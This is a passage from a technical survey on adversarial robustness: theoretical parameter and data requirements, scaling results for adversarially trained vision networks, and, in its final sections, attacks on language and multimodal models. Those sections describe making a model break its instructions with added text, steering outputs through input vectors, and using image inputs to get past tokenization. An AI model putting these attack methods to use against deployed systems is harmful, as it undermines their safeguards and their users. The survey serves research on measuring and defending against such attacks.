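Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, and called the comparison highly speculative. They guessed that the digits have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, in which case the law would require 1 to 9 million parameters. The networks' robust accuracy had jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The prediction is closer than the 60,000 given by the rule of one parameter per example, but the networks became fairly robust at less than a quarter of the predicted minimum.

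Bubeck and Sellke predicted that good robust models for ImageNet would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. At the time, networks trained for robustness on ImageNet had between 100 million and 1 billion, so Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

This prediction depends on a guess about the effective dimension of the images. Bubeck and Sellke took 14 million images of about 200,000 values each and assumed that the effective dimension was roughly a hundred times smaller than the number of values. Multiplying the number of images by a dimension of 2,000 gives 28 billion parameters. They also cite a measured estimate of about 40, which gives 560 million parameters, a size that some networks had already reached. The prediction also depends on the number of images, and researchers usually train on the 1,000-class part of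 ImageNet, which has only about 1.28 million.

| Data | Examples | Parameters if d = 40 | Parameters if d = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1.28 million | 51 million | 2.6 billion |
| ImageNet, all images | 14 million | 560 million | 28 billion |
| Hypothetical web collection | 5 billion | 200 billion | 10 trillion |

The last row is only an illustration. It uses an invented number of image–text pairs and takes its dimensions from ImageNet. A model with a trillion parameters would have five times the number it needs under one assumption and a tenth of the number it needs under the other.

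The higher figure could be right. Bubeck and Sellke point out that data on a small sphere of radius r behave as if they had d/r² dimensions, because isoperimetry depends on distances as well as directions. A 40-dimensional set with a radius of 0.14 would count as about 2,000-dimensional. A real prediction would require measuring how tightly smooth functions concentrate on photographs, which an estimate of intrinsic dimension doesn't capture.

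### Noisy labels and memorisation

Without label noise, a small model might fit every label with a smooth function, and the law could not rule that out. However, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited data sets are inaccurate or mislabelled. If 3.3% of two-class labels are flipped at random, σ² is 0.128. For a model that fits every label, the formula then requires about an eighth as many parameters as it would if the labels were coin tosses. Bubeck and Sellke prefer to count the difficult part of the task as noise too, but their theorem doesn't cover that interpretation.

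The law applies only if the model also fits the noise in its training data. Adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 fit nearly all their training data, even under attack. Developers can avoid this by stopping training early, which helped in experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter that Bubeck and Sellke cite.

The premise that a model memorises the random part of its labels is doubtful for large language models and other models that see most of their data about once. When such a model first meets an example, it can't yet have memorised the random part of that label. It could still memorise some of it afterwards, especially if the example is repeated. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) argue that language models have well over the capacity needed for near-zero training loss. But the law applies to what a model has fitted, and a model may never use that capacity.

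A model's size also limits what it can memorise. Peter proves that a model can't fit below the noise level unless its number of parameters, times a logarithmic factor, is at least about nτ²/1,024. If the data set grows far beyond this point and the model doesn't, the law no longer applies, because the model can't fit below the noise level.

### Data without isoperimetry

The factor d comes from the assumption of isoperimetry. Measurements on CIFAR-10 found much less concentration than the theorems that cover every classifier assume, so the factor may be too large for real images. Wu and colleagues dropped the assumption and proved that, for any data in a bounded region, a model that fits noise has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/p). Under this bound, about n parameters could be enough for robustness.

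They consider this consistent with reports that a network with a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. But for an intrinsic dimension between 9 and 32, the original law requires 450,000 to 1.6 million parameters. That range includes one million, so the reports are consistent with both versions of the law.

Peter studied an intermediate case, in which smooth functions still concentrate but extreme values are more common. The original bound holds as long as the number of parameters isn't much larger than the number of examples. For larger models, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant falls faster, roughly as n√d/p, so the proven requirement for a smooth fit is only about n√d parameters. For 3,072-dimensional data, that is about 55 parameters per example instead of 3,072.

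Wu and colleagues also proved a bound that doesn't depend on the number of parameters. In a bounded region with d dimensions, n points can't all be much farther apart than n^(−1/d). If close neighbours have different noisy labels, any function that fits them must be steep, so its Lipschitz constant is at least of order n^(1/d). Wu and colleagues conclude that very large data sets can hurt robustness, however large the model.

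At realistic sizes, this bound has almost no effect. With 5 billion examples and 40 dimensions, n^(1/d) is only 1.75, and doubling it would take about a trillion times as much data. The theorem also divides n^(1/d) by at least 768, so in 40 dimensions it guarantees a Lipschitz constant above 1 only with more than 10¹¹⁵ examples.

### Enough parameters don't make a model robust

A model can satisfy the law without being robust, because the law gives only a necessary condition. Peter cites results by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, which keep their first layer random and train only the last. In their setting, adding parameters does not make these models robust, but a linearised network with suitable activations becomes robust at about nd parameters.

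A function can fit its training data smoothly and still make useless predictions on new inputs. The function made of bumps fits the training data with about nd parameters and a small Lipschitz constant, but it outputs zero for almost every new random point on the sphere, because the point is too far from every bump.

The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure of a classifier's robustness. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 multiplies the constant by 1,000 without changing any labels. The constant also describes only the steepest point in the input space. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy labels with an exponentially small average squared gradient.

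Von Berg and colleagues therefore replaced it with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They prove that, for a finite set of possible classifiers and under isoperimetry and some technical conditions, a classifier that fits noise has an average distance of at most about √(p/(nd)). A large distance again requires about nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the measured distance grew with network width.

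More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the law to errors under attack on new data. If a model with Lipschitz constant L has fitted the noise by a margin τ, its average squared error under attacks of size ε is higher on new data than on the training data by at least

σ² − (√(σ² − τ) + Lε)².

If 3.3% of labels are flipped and the model fits the training labels perfectly, with L = 2 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.088. This is because the error on new data includes noise that no model can predict, while a smooth model has memorised the noise in its training labels, so its predictions stay close to those labels under small attacks.

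They also looked for a lower limit on L. The limit over all smooth functions is again of order n^(1/d). The limit among functions with small errors depends on the attack budget and the size of the errors, but not directly on the number of parameters. This limit is informative only if τ exceeds 2C · n^(−1/d) plus some smaller terms, where C is an unspecified constant. Since τ can't exceed 1, meeting this condition in 40 dimensions would take more than a trillion examples if C were 1.

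### Robustness on new inputs can take more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found that an adversarially trained network correctly classified nearly all CIFAR-10 training images under attack but only 47% of test images. They argue that the gap may arise because the training set is too small, and they describe a simple task in which this is provably the cause.

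The task is to separate two normally distributed classes of inputs, each input having d values. Each value averages +1 or −1 in one class and the opposite in the other, and the noise is much larger than these averages. The classifier has to learn the pattern of signs, and it can use a single training example as its weights. With 3,072 values and a noise level of 4.5, its error rate on unaltered inputs is about 0.4%, because the noise mostly cancels out over so many values.

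An L∞ attack exploits the noise that the classifier has copied into its weights. The damage is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and random errors increase that sum whatever their sign. An attack with a budget of 0.25 makes the classifier get about 40% of inputs wrong. Averaging four examples reduces the noise in the weights enough to bring that error below 1%. If the inputs have 150,528 values, and the noise is raised so that one example is still enough without an attack, getting the error under attack below 1% takes twelve examples.

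Schmidt and colleagues prove that the number of examples must grow roughly in proportion to ε²√d when the budget ε isn't too small. This holds for any learning method or model, because fewer examples don't contain enough information about the signs.

The extra data needed for robustness depends on the data distribution, as both Schmidt and colleagues and a survey by Xiong and colleagues report. Schmidt and colleagues show this with a second task in which every value is +1 or −1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two removes any attack with a budget below 1, so one example is again enough. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and rounding them in a similar way greatly reduced the number of digits needed for robustness. Rounding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 house-number images, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust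 accuracy as the training set grew.

### Tasks that need exponentially large networks

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that for some tasks, no network of a practical size can represent a robust classifier, so even unlimited data would not help. These include some tasks whose classes a flat boundary separates perfectly.

The construction starts with a grid of points on a flat surface that cuts the input cube in half. It moves each point slightly off the surface, to one side for class A and to the other for class B, in any pattern. The surface then separates the classes without error, but an attacker can move any point back onto it. A robust classifier has to bend around the points and, in effect, store the class of nearly every one. A grid with K points along each of d − 1 directions has K^(d−1) points, so the network must be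 exponentially large in d.

If points of different classes are at least a distance s apart and each input has d values, robustness requires at least on the order of s^(−(d−1)/6) parameters. An L∞ budget of 8/255 requires s to be above 16/255. At that separation, the bound for inputs with 3,072 values is more than 10⁶⁰⁰ parameters. Li and colleagues conjecture that limits of this kind, rather than poor training methods, explain the loss of robust accuracy on new data.

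The theorem concerns the worst possible arrangement of classes, and real classes aren't random patterns on a grid. Low intrinsic dimension also greatly weakens the bound. For data on a k-dimensional surface, it becomes (s√(d/k))^(−k/2), which is still exponential in k. But for CIFAR-10, with k = 28 and the same s, the bound is only about 360, leaving out an unspecified constant. For photographs with 150,528 values and 40 intrinsic dimensions, it is below 1. The theorem therefore doesn't show that robust image classifiers must be impractically large.

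### Different tasks, different requirements

These results can all be true because they ask different things of a model.

| Result | What the model must do | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Sellke | Fit noisy labels smoothly, under isoperimetry | At least about nd parameters |
| Wu and colleagues | Fit noisy labels smoothly, for any bounded data | At least about n parameters |
| Li and colleagues, training | Resist attacks on well-separated training examples | About nd parameters are enough |
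| Li and colleagues, new inputs | Resist attacks in the worst possible task | Parameters exponential in d |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Resist attacks on two normally distributed classes | About ε²√d examples |

The task of Schmidt and colleagues needs only d parameters, one weight for each input value, because the classifier averages the examples and doesn't have to fit each one. Adding parameters would not make up for having too few examples. In the worst-case task of Li and colleagues, a model with too few parameters would not become robust even if it were trained on more data.

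Even for robustness on the training set alone, the number of parameters needed depends on the attack budget, the largest perturbation allowed. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) studies how many parameters a ReLU network needs to give the right label everywhere within that budget of each training example. When the budget is small compared with the distance between classes, the network needs about √n parameters for n examples, the same as for memorising them without any attack. The number grows as the budget approaches that distance. Such a network's output can still change steeply between the examples, which a small Lipschitz constant would rule out.

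More data should help a model that averages out the noise in its labels but can harm one that memorises it, which is why the two results seem to disagree. In the task of Schmidt and colleagues, each new example makes the classifier more robust because averaging removes noise from the weights. In the law of robustness, a model of fixed size that memorises more noisy labels has to become steeper, in proportion to the square root of the number of examples. Memorising twice as many examples without a steeper model would require twice as many parameters.

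## What has happened as vision models have grown

The effect of growth depends on whether networks are trained on adversarial examples, and most large vision networks are not. Without such training, larger networks are much more robust to noise, masks and unusual styles, but they have shown no resistance to gradient attacks in the few available tests. Adversarially trained networks have become steadily harder to fool. On ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 4/255, their best robust accuracy rose from about 38% in 2020 to 71% in 2024.

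### Ordinary training

The broadest survey of ordinarily trained networks comes from Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 networks on ImageNet, with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered the pictures in six ways, which included random shifts in colour and brightness, geometric patterns laid over the picture, common corruptions, and artistic renditions of the same objects. The average attack success rate, in per cent, fell with size roughly as

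141.2 − 13.4 · log₁₀(number of parameters).

Each tenfold increase in parameters went with a success rate 13.4 points lower. The same kind of fit for training data gave a drop of 3.2 points per tenfold increase. Since larger networks usually get more data, the researchers also fitted both at once, and the drop was then 12.5 points for size and only 0.5 for data.

Individual networks differ widely from the fit. The formula gives a rate of 20% for DINOv2-G, a 1.1-billion-parameter network trained on unlabelled images, but the measured rate was 10.3%, the lowest of any network. The SigLIP networks came close to that rate after training on about 155 times as many images. Zimmerli and colleagues take this as evidence that careful selection of training images matters more than their number.

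The fitted line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters, twelve times the size of the largest network tested. A network of that size could still be vulnerable. The line has to flatten out somewhere, since a success rate can't fall below zero, and none of the six kinds of change involves searching for a network's weak points. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient attacks, which do involve such a search, to future work.

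The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same network. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD and a search that needs no gradients. It also lists accuracy under common corruptions such as fog and blur.

| Ordinarily trained network | Unaltered images | Common corruptions | AutoAttack |
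|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 73.5% | 0.0% at 8/255 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.5% | 39.5% | 0.0% at 4/255 |

These networks are small by current standards, and there are few results from gradient attacks on large encoders. Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2021 demonstration by Fort that CLIP has adversarial examples. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares several image encoders inside LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. Under the strongest attack, with a budget of 8/255, LLaVA scored 0 with the ordinary CLIP encoder and 32.4 with an adversarially trained encoder of about a billion parameters.

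A score of zero fits the gradient account, in which size alone does little for robustness, but it could also hide some progress. If a larger encoder needed twice as large a change as a smaller one, both would still score zero as long as both changes were within the attack budget. To find a trend, researchers would have to measure the smallest successful change for several sizes of one model family, such as DINOv2, at the same numerical precision. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that attacks on CLIP are significantly stronger with 32-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, so some published robustness figures may be too high.

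### A scaling law for adversarial training

CIFAR-10 is one of the simplest image sets in use, yet by early 2024 the best robust accuracy on it was still only 71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how much of the remaining gap more scale could close. They adversarially trained eight networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million artificial images from generators of varying quality. Nearly every image appeared only once in training, as is common for language models. The loss on the test set followed a formula that researchers also use for language models:

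L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited, and it is higher when the artificial images are less realistic.

With good images, the formula implies that developers should increase parameters and data at about the same rate. The previous leading networks were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter network with the same amount of computation as an earlier 267-million-parameter one, and the smaller network was about one percentage point more robust, at 71.6%. A larger network trained with more computation reached 73.7% robustness and 93.7% accuracy on unaltered images.

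They estimate that even unlimited scale and perfectly realistic images would raise robust accuracy only to about 90%. Reaching the level they estimate for people, which is close to that limit, would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations. In their fit, the best network size grows as the 0.48th power of computation, so a billion times more computation would call for about 20,000 times as many parameters, or several trillion.

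The estimate extrapolates a billionfold beyond the largest run, from a fit to networks that differ in size by a factor of about 50 and in training data by a factor of 20. Bartoldson and colleagues also call for a more efficient training method, which would change the constants in the fit.

Entries in RobustBench support the emphasis on data, because several teams have trained the same network design on different images.

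| Network | Training images | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 alone | 57.1% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 and extra images | 65.9% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 and images from a better generator | 70.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 and images from a better generator | 67.3% |

Better data and some improvements in method added 13.6 points at a fixed size. Switching to the larger design, which has about seven times as many parameters, added 3.4 points. This fits the task that Schmidt and colleagues studied, where extra parameters can't make up for a shortage of examples.

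Some of the robustness gained by training on artificial images may not carry over to new pictures. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) found that the test images benefiting most were those with the closest matches among the artificial images. It also reports that training on only the 1% of artificial images most similar to the test images can give about as much robustness as training on all of them. The generators may therefore be supplying near-copies of the test set, in which case the scores overstate how robust the networks would be on other images.

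### Where the 90% ceiling comes from

To find out why the fitted curve levels off, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the research team labelled these images and were right about 64% of the time. If people would also correctly label the 7,371 images that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling for networks.

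Many of the attacked images no longer showed their original class. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of four raters (the three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some were unreadable, but in 39% of the 727, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. RobustBench still counts those as failures because it applies the corrupted-instance definition. Without the invalid images, the network scores 79.5% and people score 96.5%.

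The ceiling therefore seems to come at least partly from the test. An L∞ budget of 8/255 is enough to change what some 32×32 images show if the attacker targets a robust network, whose gradients tend to match what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a study by Gaziv and colleagues in which people were also easier to fool with images made by attacking robust networks.

The close match between 90.5% and the fitted ceiling is weaker evidence than it looks. All three people belonged to the research team. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of these images, so part of their shortfall comes from small, blurry pictures rather than the attack. The attack also targeted the network, not people, so 90.5% is not a robust accuracy for people, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, the average person correctly labelled about 1,700 images that had fooled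 the network, nearly 17% of the test set. Invalid images do not explain those failures.

### ImageNet and pictures from the web

Adversarial training takes so much computation that it was long limited to small networks and small data sets. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation by doing most of the training on shrunken pictures with one- or two-step attacks, then training briefly on full-size pictures with three-step attacks. They estimate that using full-size pictures and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation. For web pictures, which have captions instead of labels, they trained the network to match attacked pictures to their captions.

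The experiments varied the network, the data and the length of training. The networks are vision transformers. ViT-B has about 90 million parameters, ViT-L has about 300 million, and ViT-H is larger. The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Network | Different training images | Images seen, with repeats | Computation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 1.28 million | 0.29 billion | 1 | 52.5% |
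| ViT-L | 1.28 million | 0.29 billion | 3.4 | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | 1.28 million | 0.29 billion | 11 | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | 13 million | 0.29 billion | 3.4 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | 13 million | 0.83 billion | 6.8 | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | 13 million | 0.83 billion | 16 | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | 400 million | 2.6 billion | 18 | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | 1.3 billion | 5.2 billion | 77 | 68.2% |

On the smallest data set, replacing ViT-B with ViT-H took eleven times the computation and gained only 2.4 points. Training ViT-L on ten times as many distinct images gained 1.4 points with no extra computation, and training it almost three times as long on those images gained another 2.2. ViT-H was only 0.2 points better than ViT-L on the smallest set but 2.2 points better on the next larger set, so ViT-H needed more data before its extra size helped much.

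The largest gains came with the web collections, where the number of images, the length of training and the amount of computation all increased together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Wang and colleagues saw no sign that the gains were levelling off.

After final training on 336×336-pixel images, their largest network, ViT-g (1.013 billion parameters), correctly classified 83.9% of unaltered images and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. ViT-H, trained on the same data, reached 69.8% under attack. The best earlier network, with 197 million parameters, had reached 78.9% on unaltered images and 59.6% under attack. The share of correctly classified images that the attack caused the network to misclassify fell from 24% to 15%, so most of the improvement came from resisting attacks rather than from better accuracy on unaltered images.

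Later work has raised the record only slightly. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, which they attribute to synthetic images and larger models. Researchers have also applied web-scale adversarial training to CLIP. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes a CLIP model trained on 1.3 billion web images in three stages. Over those stages, the resolution rose from 112 to 336 pixels per side, and the attack went from two steps to four.

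### The current records

In May 2026, RobustBench's tables of downloadable networks had these results at the top:

| Images | Budget | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Year of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 2024 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 2023 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 2023 |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.6% | 59.7% | 2023 |

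The tables don't include the two ImageNet results above 70%, so the ranking understates what researchers have achieved on ImageNet. The top CIFAR-10 result is still from Bartoldson and colleagues.

A WideResNet-70-16 from the same 2023 project lost 24% of its correct answers to the attack on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 43% on CIFAR-100, which has 100. Ambient dimension can't explain that difference, because images in both datasets have 3,072 values.

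The ImageNet budget is half as large per value as the CIFAR-10 budget, which helps explain why the ImageNet figures look high by comparison. Any of these figures may fall if someone finds a better attack. This happened to MeanSparse, a defence that suppresses small variations in a network's features. Its CIFAR-100 score was 44.8% under AutoAttack, but an attack better adapted to the defence lowered it to 42.3%, the figure RobustBench now lists.

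### Attacks that training did not cover

Wang and colleagues trained ViT-g against L∞ attacks only, but it also resisted L2 and L1 attacks. Its robust accuracy was 70.4% at an L2 budget of 2 and 46.7% at an L1 budget of 75. The best earlier figures for networks trained only against L∞ attacks were 56.2% and 33.8%.

Higher image resolution explains part of these scores, but not most of the improvement. The earlier network scored 47.0% under the L2 attack on images of 224 by 224 pixels and 56.2% on images of 320 by 320, without further training. At the larger size, a fixed L2 budget allows only half the mean squared distortion. ViT-g's images were about as large, so its 14-point gain over 56.2% must come mostly from something other than resolution.

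A network's design also affects its robustness. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced a vision transformer's first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutional layers. This and other small changes made networks more robust to the L∞ attacks used in training and helped even more against L1 and L2 attacks.

Larger perturbations still lower performance a lot. In the 2026 comparison, LLaVA with the billion-parameter robust encoder scored 51.0 at 4/255 but 39.5 at 8/255, and the strongest attack at 8/255 lowered its score to 32.4.

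Adversarial training improves average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but not on foggy ones. On 1,000 images with heavy fog, an ordinary network got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Zimmerli and colleagues found a similar limit when they fine-tuned ResNet-50s on pictures covered by geometric patterns. The networks learned to handle patterns with new shapes and sizes, but not new colours.

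### The prediction for ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke predicted in 2021 that good robust models for ImageNet would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. A network with one billion parameters has since reached a robust accuracy of 71%. They didn't say how high robust accuracy must be to count as good, so this result can't refute the prediction outright, but it does refute the suggestion that robustness on ImageNet had stalled only because networks were too small. Most of the progress since then has come from training on more images for longer, and the networks are still at least ten times smaller than the prediction requires.

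The experiments with ViT-L come closest to testing the law of robustness. The network had about 240 parameters per training image on the smallest data set and fewer than one on the collection of 400 million web pictures. The law's lower limit on the network's Lipschitz constant grows with the square root of the number of training examples. That limit would have risen about 18-fold if the network had memorised the noise in the labels both times, but the network's robust accuracy rose by 7.5 points.

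This doesn't contradict the theorem, because ViT-L was trained on each web picture only about six times, with the picture adversarially perturbed each time, and probably memorised little of the noise. Networks trained this way don't need as many parameters as the law specifies.

On the smallest data set, ViT-L has about six times the parameters that the law requires if photographs have an effective dimension of 40, but only about a ninth if it is 2,000. Without a measurement of the effective dimension, either a high or a low robust accuracy would fit the law, so the observed 54.7% can't show whether the law holds.

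Ordinary vision transformers have already reached 22 billion parameters, as Wang and colleagues note, which is within the predicted range. A direct test would be to adversarially train a network of that size and compare it with a smaller one trained on the same images with the same amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues compared larger and smaller networks on CIFAR-10 using equal computation, and the smaller network did better because it could be trained on more images.

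## Language models and models that take several kinds of input

The largest models in use mainly read and write text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and predicts which token comes next. Many of these models also accept pictures, and some accept sound. An attacker can change a pixel value by a tiny amount but can only replace a token or leave it alone. Theories about many tiny changes that add up therefore don't apply to text directly, though they may apply to the vectors inside the model.

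### Which theories carry over to text

Researchers have no agreed measure of a small change to a text. They can count replaced tokens, as the L0 norm does, but limiting that count doesn't guarantee that the true label stays the same. Replacing "now" with "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while swapping half its words for synonyms may leave the meaning intact.

Many experiments on language models therefore drop the requirement that the change be small. The attacker may write anything in one part of the input, and the attack succeeds if the model breaks its instructions. Anyone could see the added text, so these inputs are not adversarial examples in the strict sense.

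| Account | What carries over to text |
|---|---|
| Concentration of measure | One version counts replaced parts of the input, but it assumes independent parts, and the words of a text depend on one another |
| Large gradients | Applies to the vectors inside the model, which can change by tiny amounts |
| Non-robust features | Text can also contain patterns that predict the right answer and that people overlook |
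| Superposition | Carries over unchanged, because it concerns how a network stores features |
| Directions without data | Real tokens produce only a limited set of vectors, so most of the vector space never occurs in training |

The last row separates attackers who can only type text, and so must combine real tokens, however strangely, from those who can set the input vectors directly and use vectors the model has never processed. Attacks through images are closer to the second case, because many multimodal models convert an image into vectors and insert them among the text vectors.

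### Controlling a model through its vectors

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much control those vectors give. He altered the vectors of the first a tokens of a random text and tried to make the model continue with a random sequence of his choice. He then recorded t, the length of sequence at which half the attempts succeeded. The relation was close to a straight line:

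t = κ · a.

The constant κ is the number of output tokens that one input vector can dictate. It was about 128 for Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters. Fort also tried altering only a fraction f of each vector's values, and requiring one change to work on m texts. The number of tokens he could dictate then followed κ · f · a/m, so it depended on how many dimensions he controlled for each text, not on how he obtained them.

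If each output token requires a fixed number of input dimensions, κ should grow in proportion to d, the number of values in a vector. The last column of the table can be used to test this prediction.

| Model | Parameters | Values per vector (d) | Output tokens per vector (κ) | Dimensions per output token (d/κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.2 |
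| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 14.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 24.4 |
| TinyStories-33M | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.2 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.1 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 47.9 |

Across the Pythia family, the parameter count grows 40-fold, while the number of dimensions an attacker needs to control per output token stays between about 15 and 24. Fort takes this as support for the idea that adversarial examples arise because a model's input has far more dimensions than its output. An image classifier has 150,528 input values and perhaps 1,000 possible answers, so an attacker controls far more values than are needed to choose the answer.

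The constant varies more outside that family. One vector controls 128 tokens in Pythia-1.4B, 78 in Phi-1.5 and 43 in Phi-1, although all three models have vectors of the same dimension. Training must therefore matter as well as dimension.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence from text compression. It measured the longest text that a model could reproduce from one specially chosen input vector. With random words, the limit was 139 tokens for the older Pythia-1.4B and 316 for the newer Llama-3.2-1B. Both use 2,048 values per vector, so Pythia needed about 15 dimensions per token and Llama about 6.5. Llama-3.1-8B reached 792 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues suspect that better pretraining lets a model use more of its input vectors' capacity. If so, better pretraining also gives anyone who can set those vectors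 more control per dimension.

Neither study limited the size of the change. They measured how much information a vector can carry into a model. Some limit on that amount follows from counting alone, since a model can't produce more different outputs than it receives different inputs. For adversarial examples, the important question is whether a *small* change is enough, and Fort left it to later work.

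Fort compared attacks on vectors with attacks on tokens. In Pythia-70M, to dictate one output token, an attacker had to replace about eight input tokens but needed only about a twenty-fourth of one vector. Most of that gap disappears when measured in bits, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. The attacker needed about 8 bits of input per bit of output with tokens and 22 with vectors. Fort concludes that splitting text into tokens is a powerful defence because it leaves the attacker few choices, and he warns that pictures bypass it.

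### Counting the attacker's choices

The same kind of count shows how much freedom a picture adds. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 is worth log₂(100,000), or 16.6 bits, so a text of 1,000 freely chosen tokens gives about 17,000 bits. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with an L∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 150,528 values can take 17 levels: unchanged, or up to eight steps in either direction. Each value is then worth log₂(17), or 4.09 bits, and the image about 615,000 bits. (The true figure is slightly lower, because values near black or white have less room to move.)

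An attacker who can make only faint changes to the picture still controls about 37 times as many bits as one who can write anything in the text. Pixel values also vary smoothly, so the attacker can use gradients to guide the search. Both facts suggest that adding image input makes a model easier to attack.

Giving an attacker more choices doesn't prove that a model is more vulnerable. An attacker has the same number of choices against an ordinary ImageNet network as against an adversarially trained one, yet robust accuracy can be zero for the first and about 70% for the second. Many of the choices may have no effect on the model. A text of 37,000 tokens also has as many bits as the picture, so an attacker already has this many choices against a model that accepts long documents.

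An experiment with image tokens shows that the count can be a poor guide. Some multimodal models convert a picture into tokens from a fixed list, much as they do with text. An encoder turns the picture into vectors and replaces each one with the nearest entry in the list, which should erase small disturbances. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues tested this in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026). The table shows accuracy for UniTok, one such tokenizer, before and after adversarial fine-tuning with a budget of 8/255.

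| Task and version | Unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels, original | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet labels, fine-tuned | 58.3% | 40.3% | 23.6% |
| Questions about pictures, original | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Questions about pictures, fine-tuned | 59.1% | 47.1% | 39.4% |

Another converter, TiTok, reduces a picture to 128 tokens. If each token came from a list of 4,096 entries, the 128 tokens would carry 1,536 bits, less than a tenth of what the 1,000-token text carries. The accuracy of a classifier that reads TiTok's tokens still fell from 93.6% to 2.6% on an easy ten-class task under attack at 2/255. Image tokens don't protect a model as text tokens do, because the attacker controls the pixels from which the encoder computes them and doesn't have to choose among the tokens directly.

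### Larger language models

The clearest data on size come from Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They trained Pythia models (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 14 billion) to sort texts into two classes. They then attacked each model by adding a few tokens to texts it had classified correctly.

Larger models were harder to fool only on some tasks. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to pick the longer of two words. The trends for Qwen2.5 were even weaker.

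These results don't fit the view that robustness follows from a low error rate. Between the smallest and largest Pythia models, the error rate fell by similar amounts on both tasks, from about 14% to 4.5% on film reviews and from about 12% to 4% on word length, but robustness improved only on film reviews.

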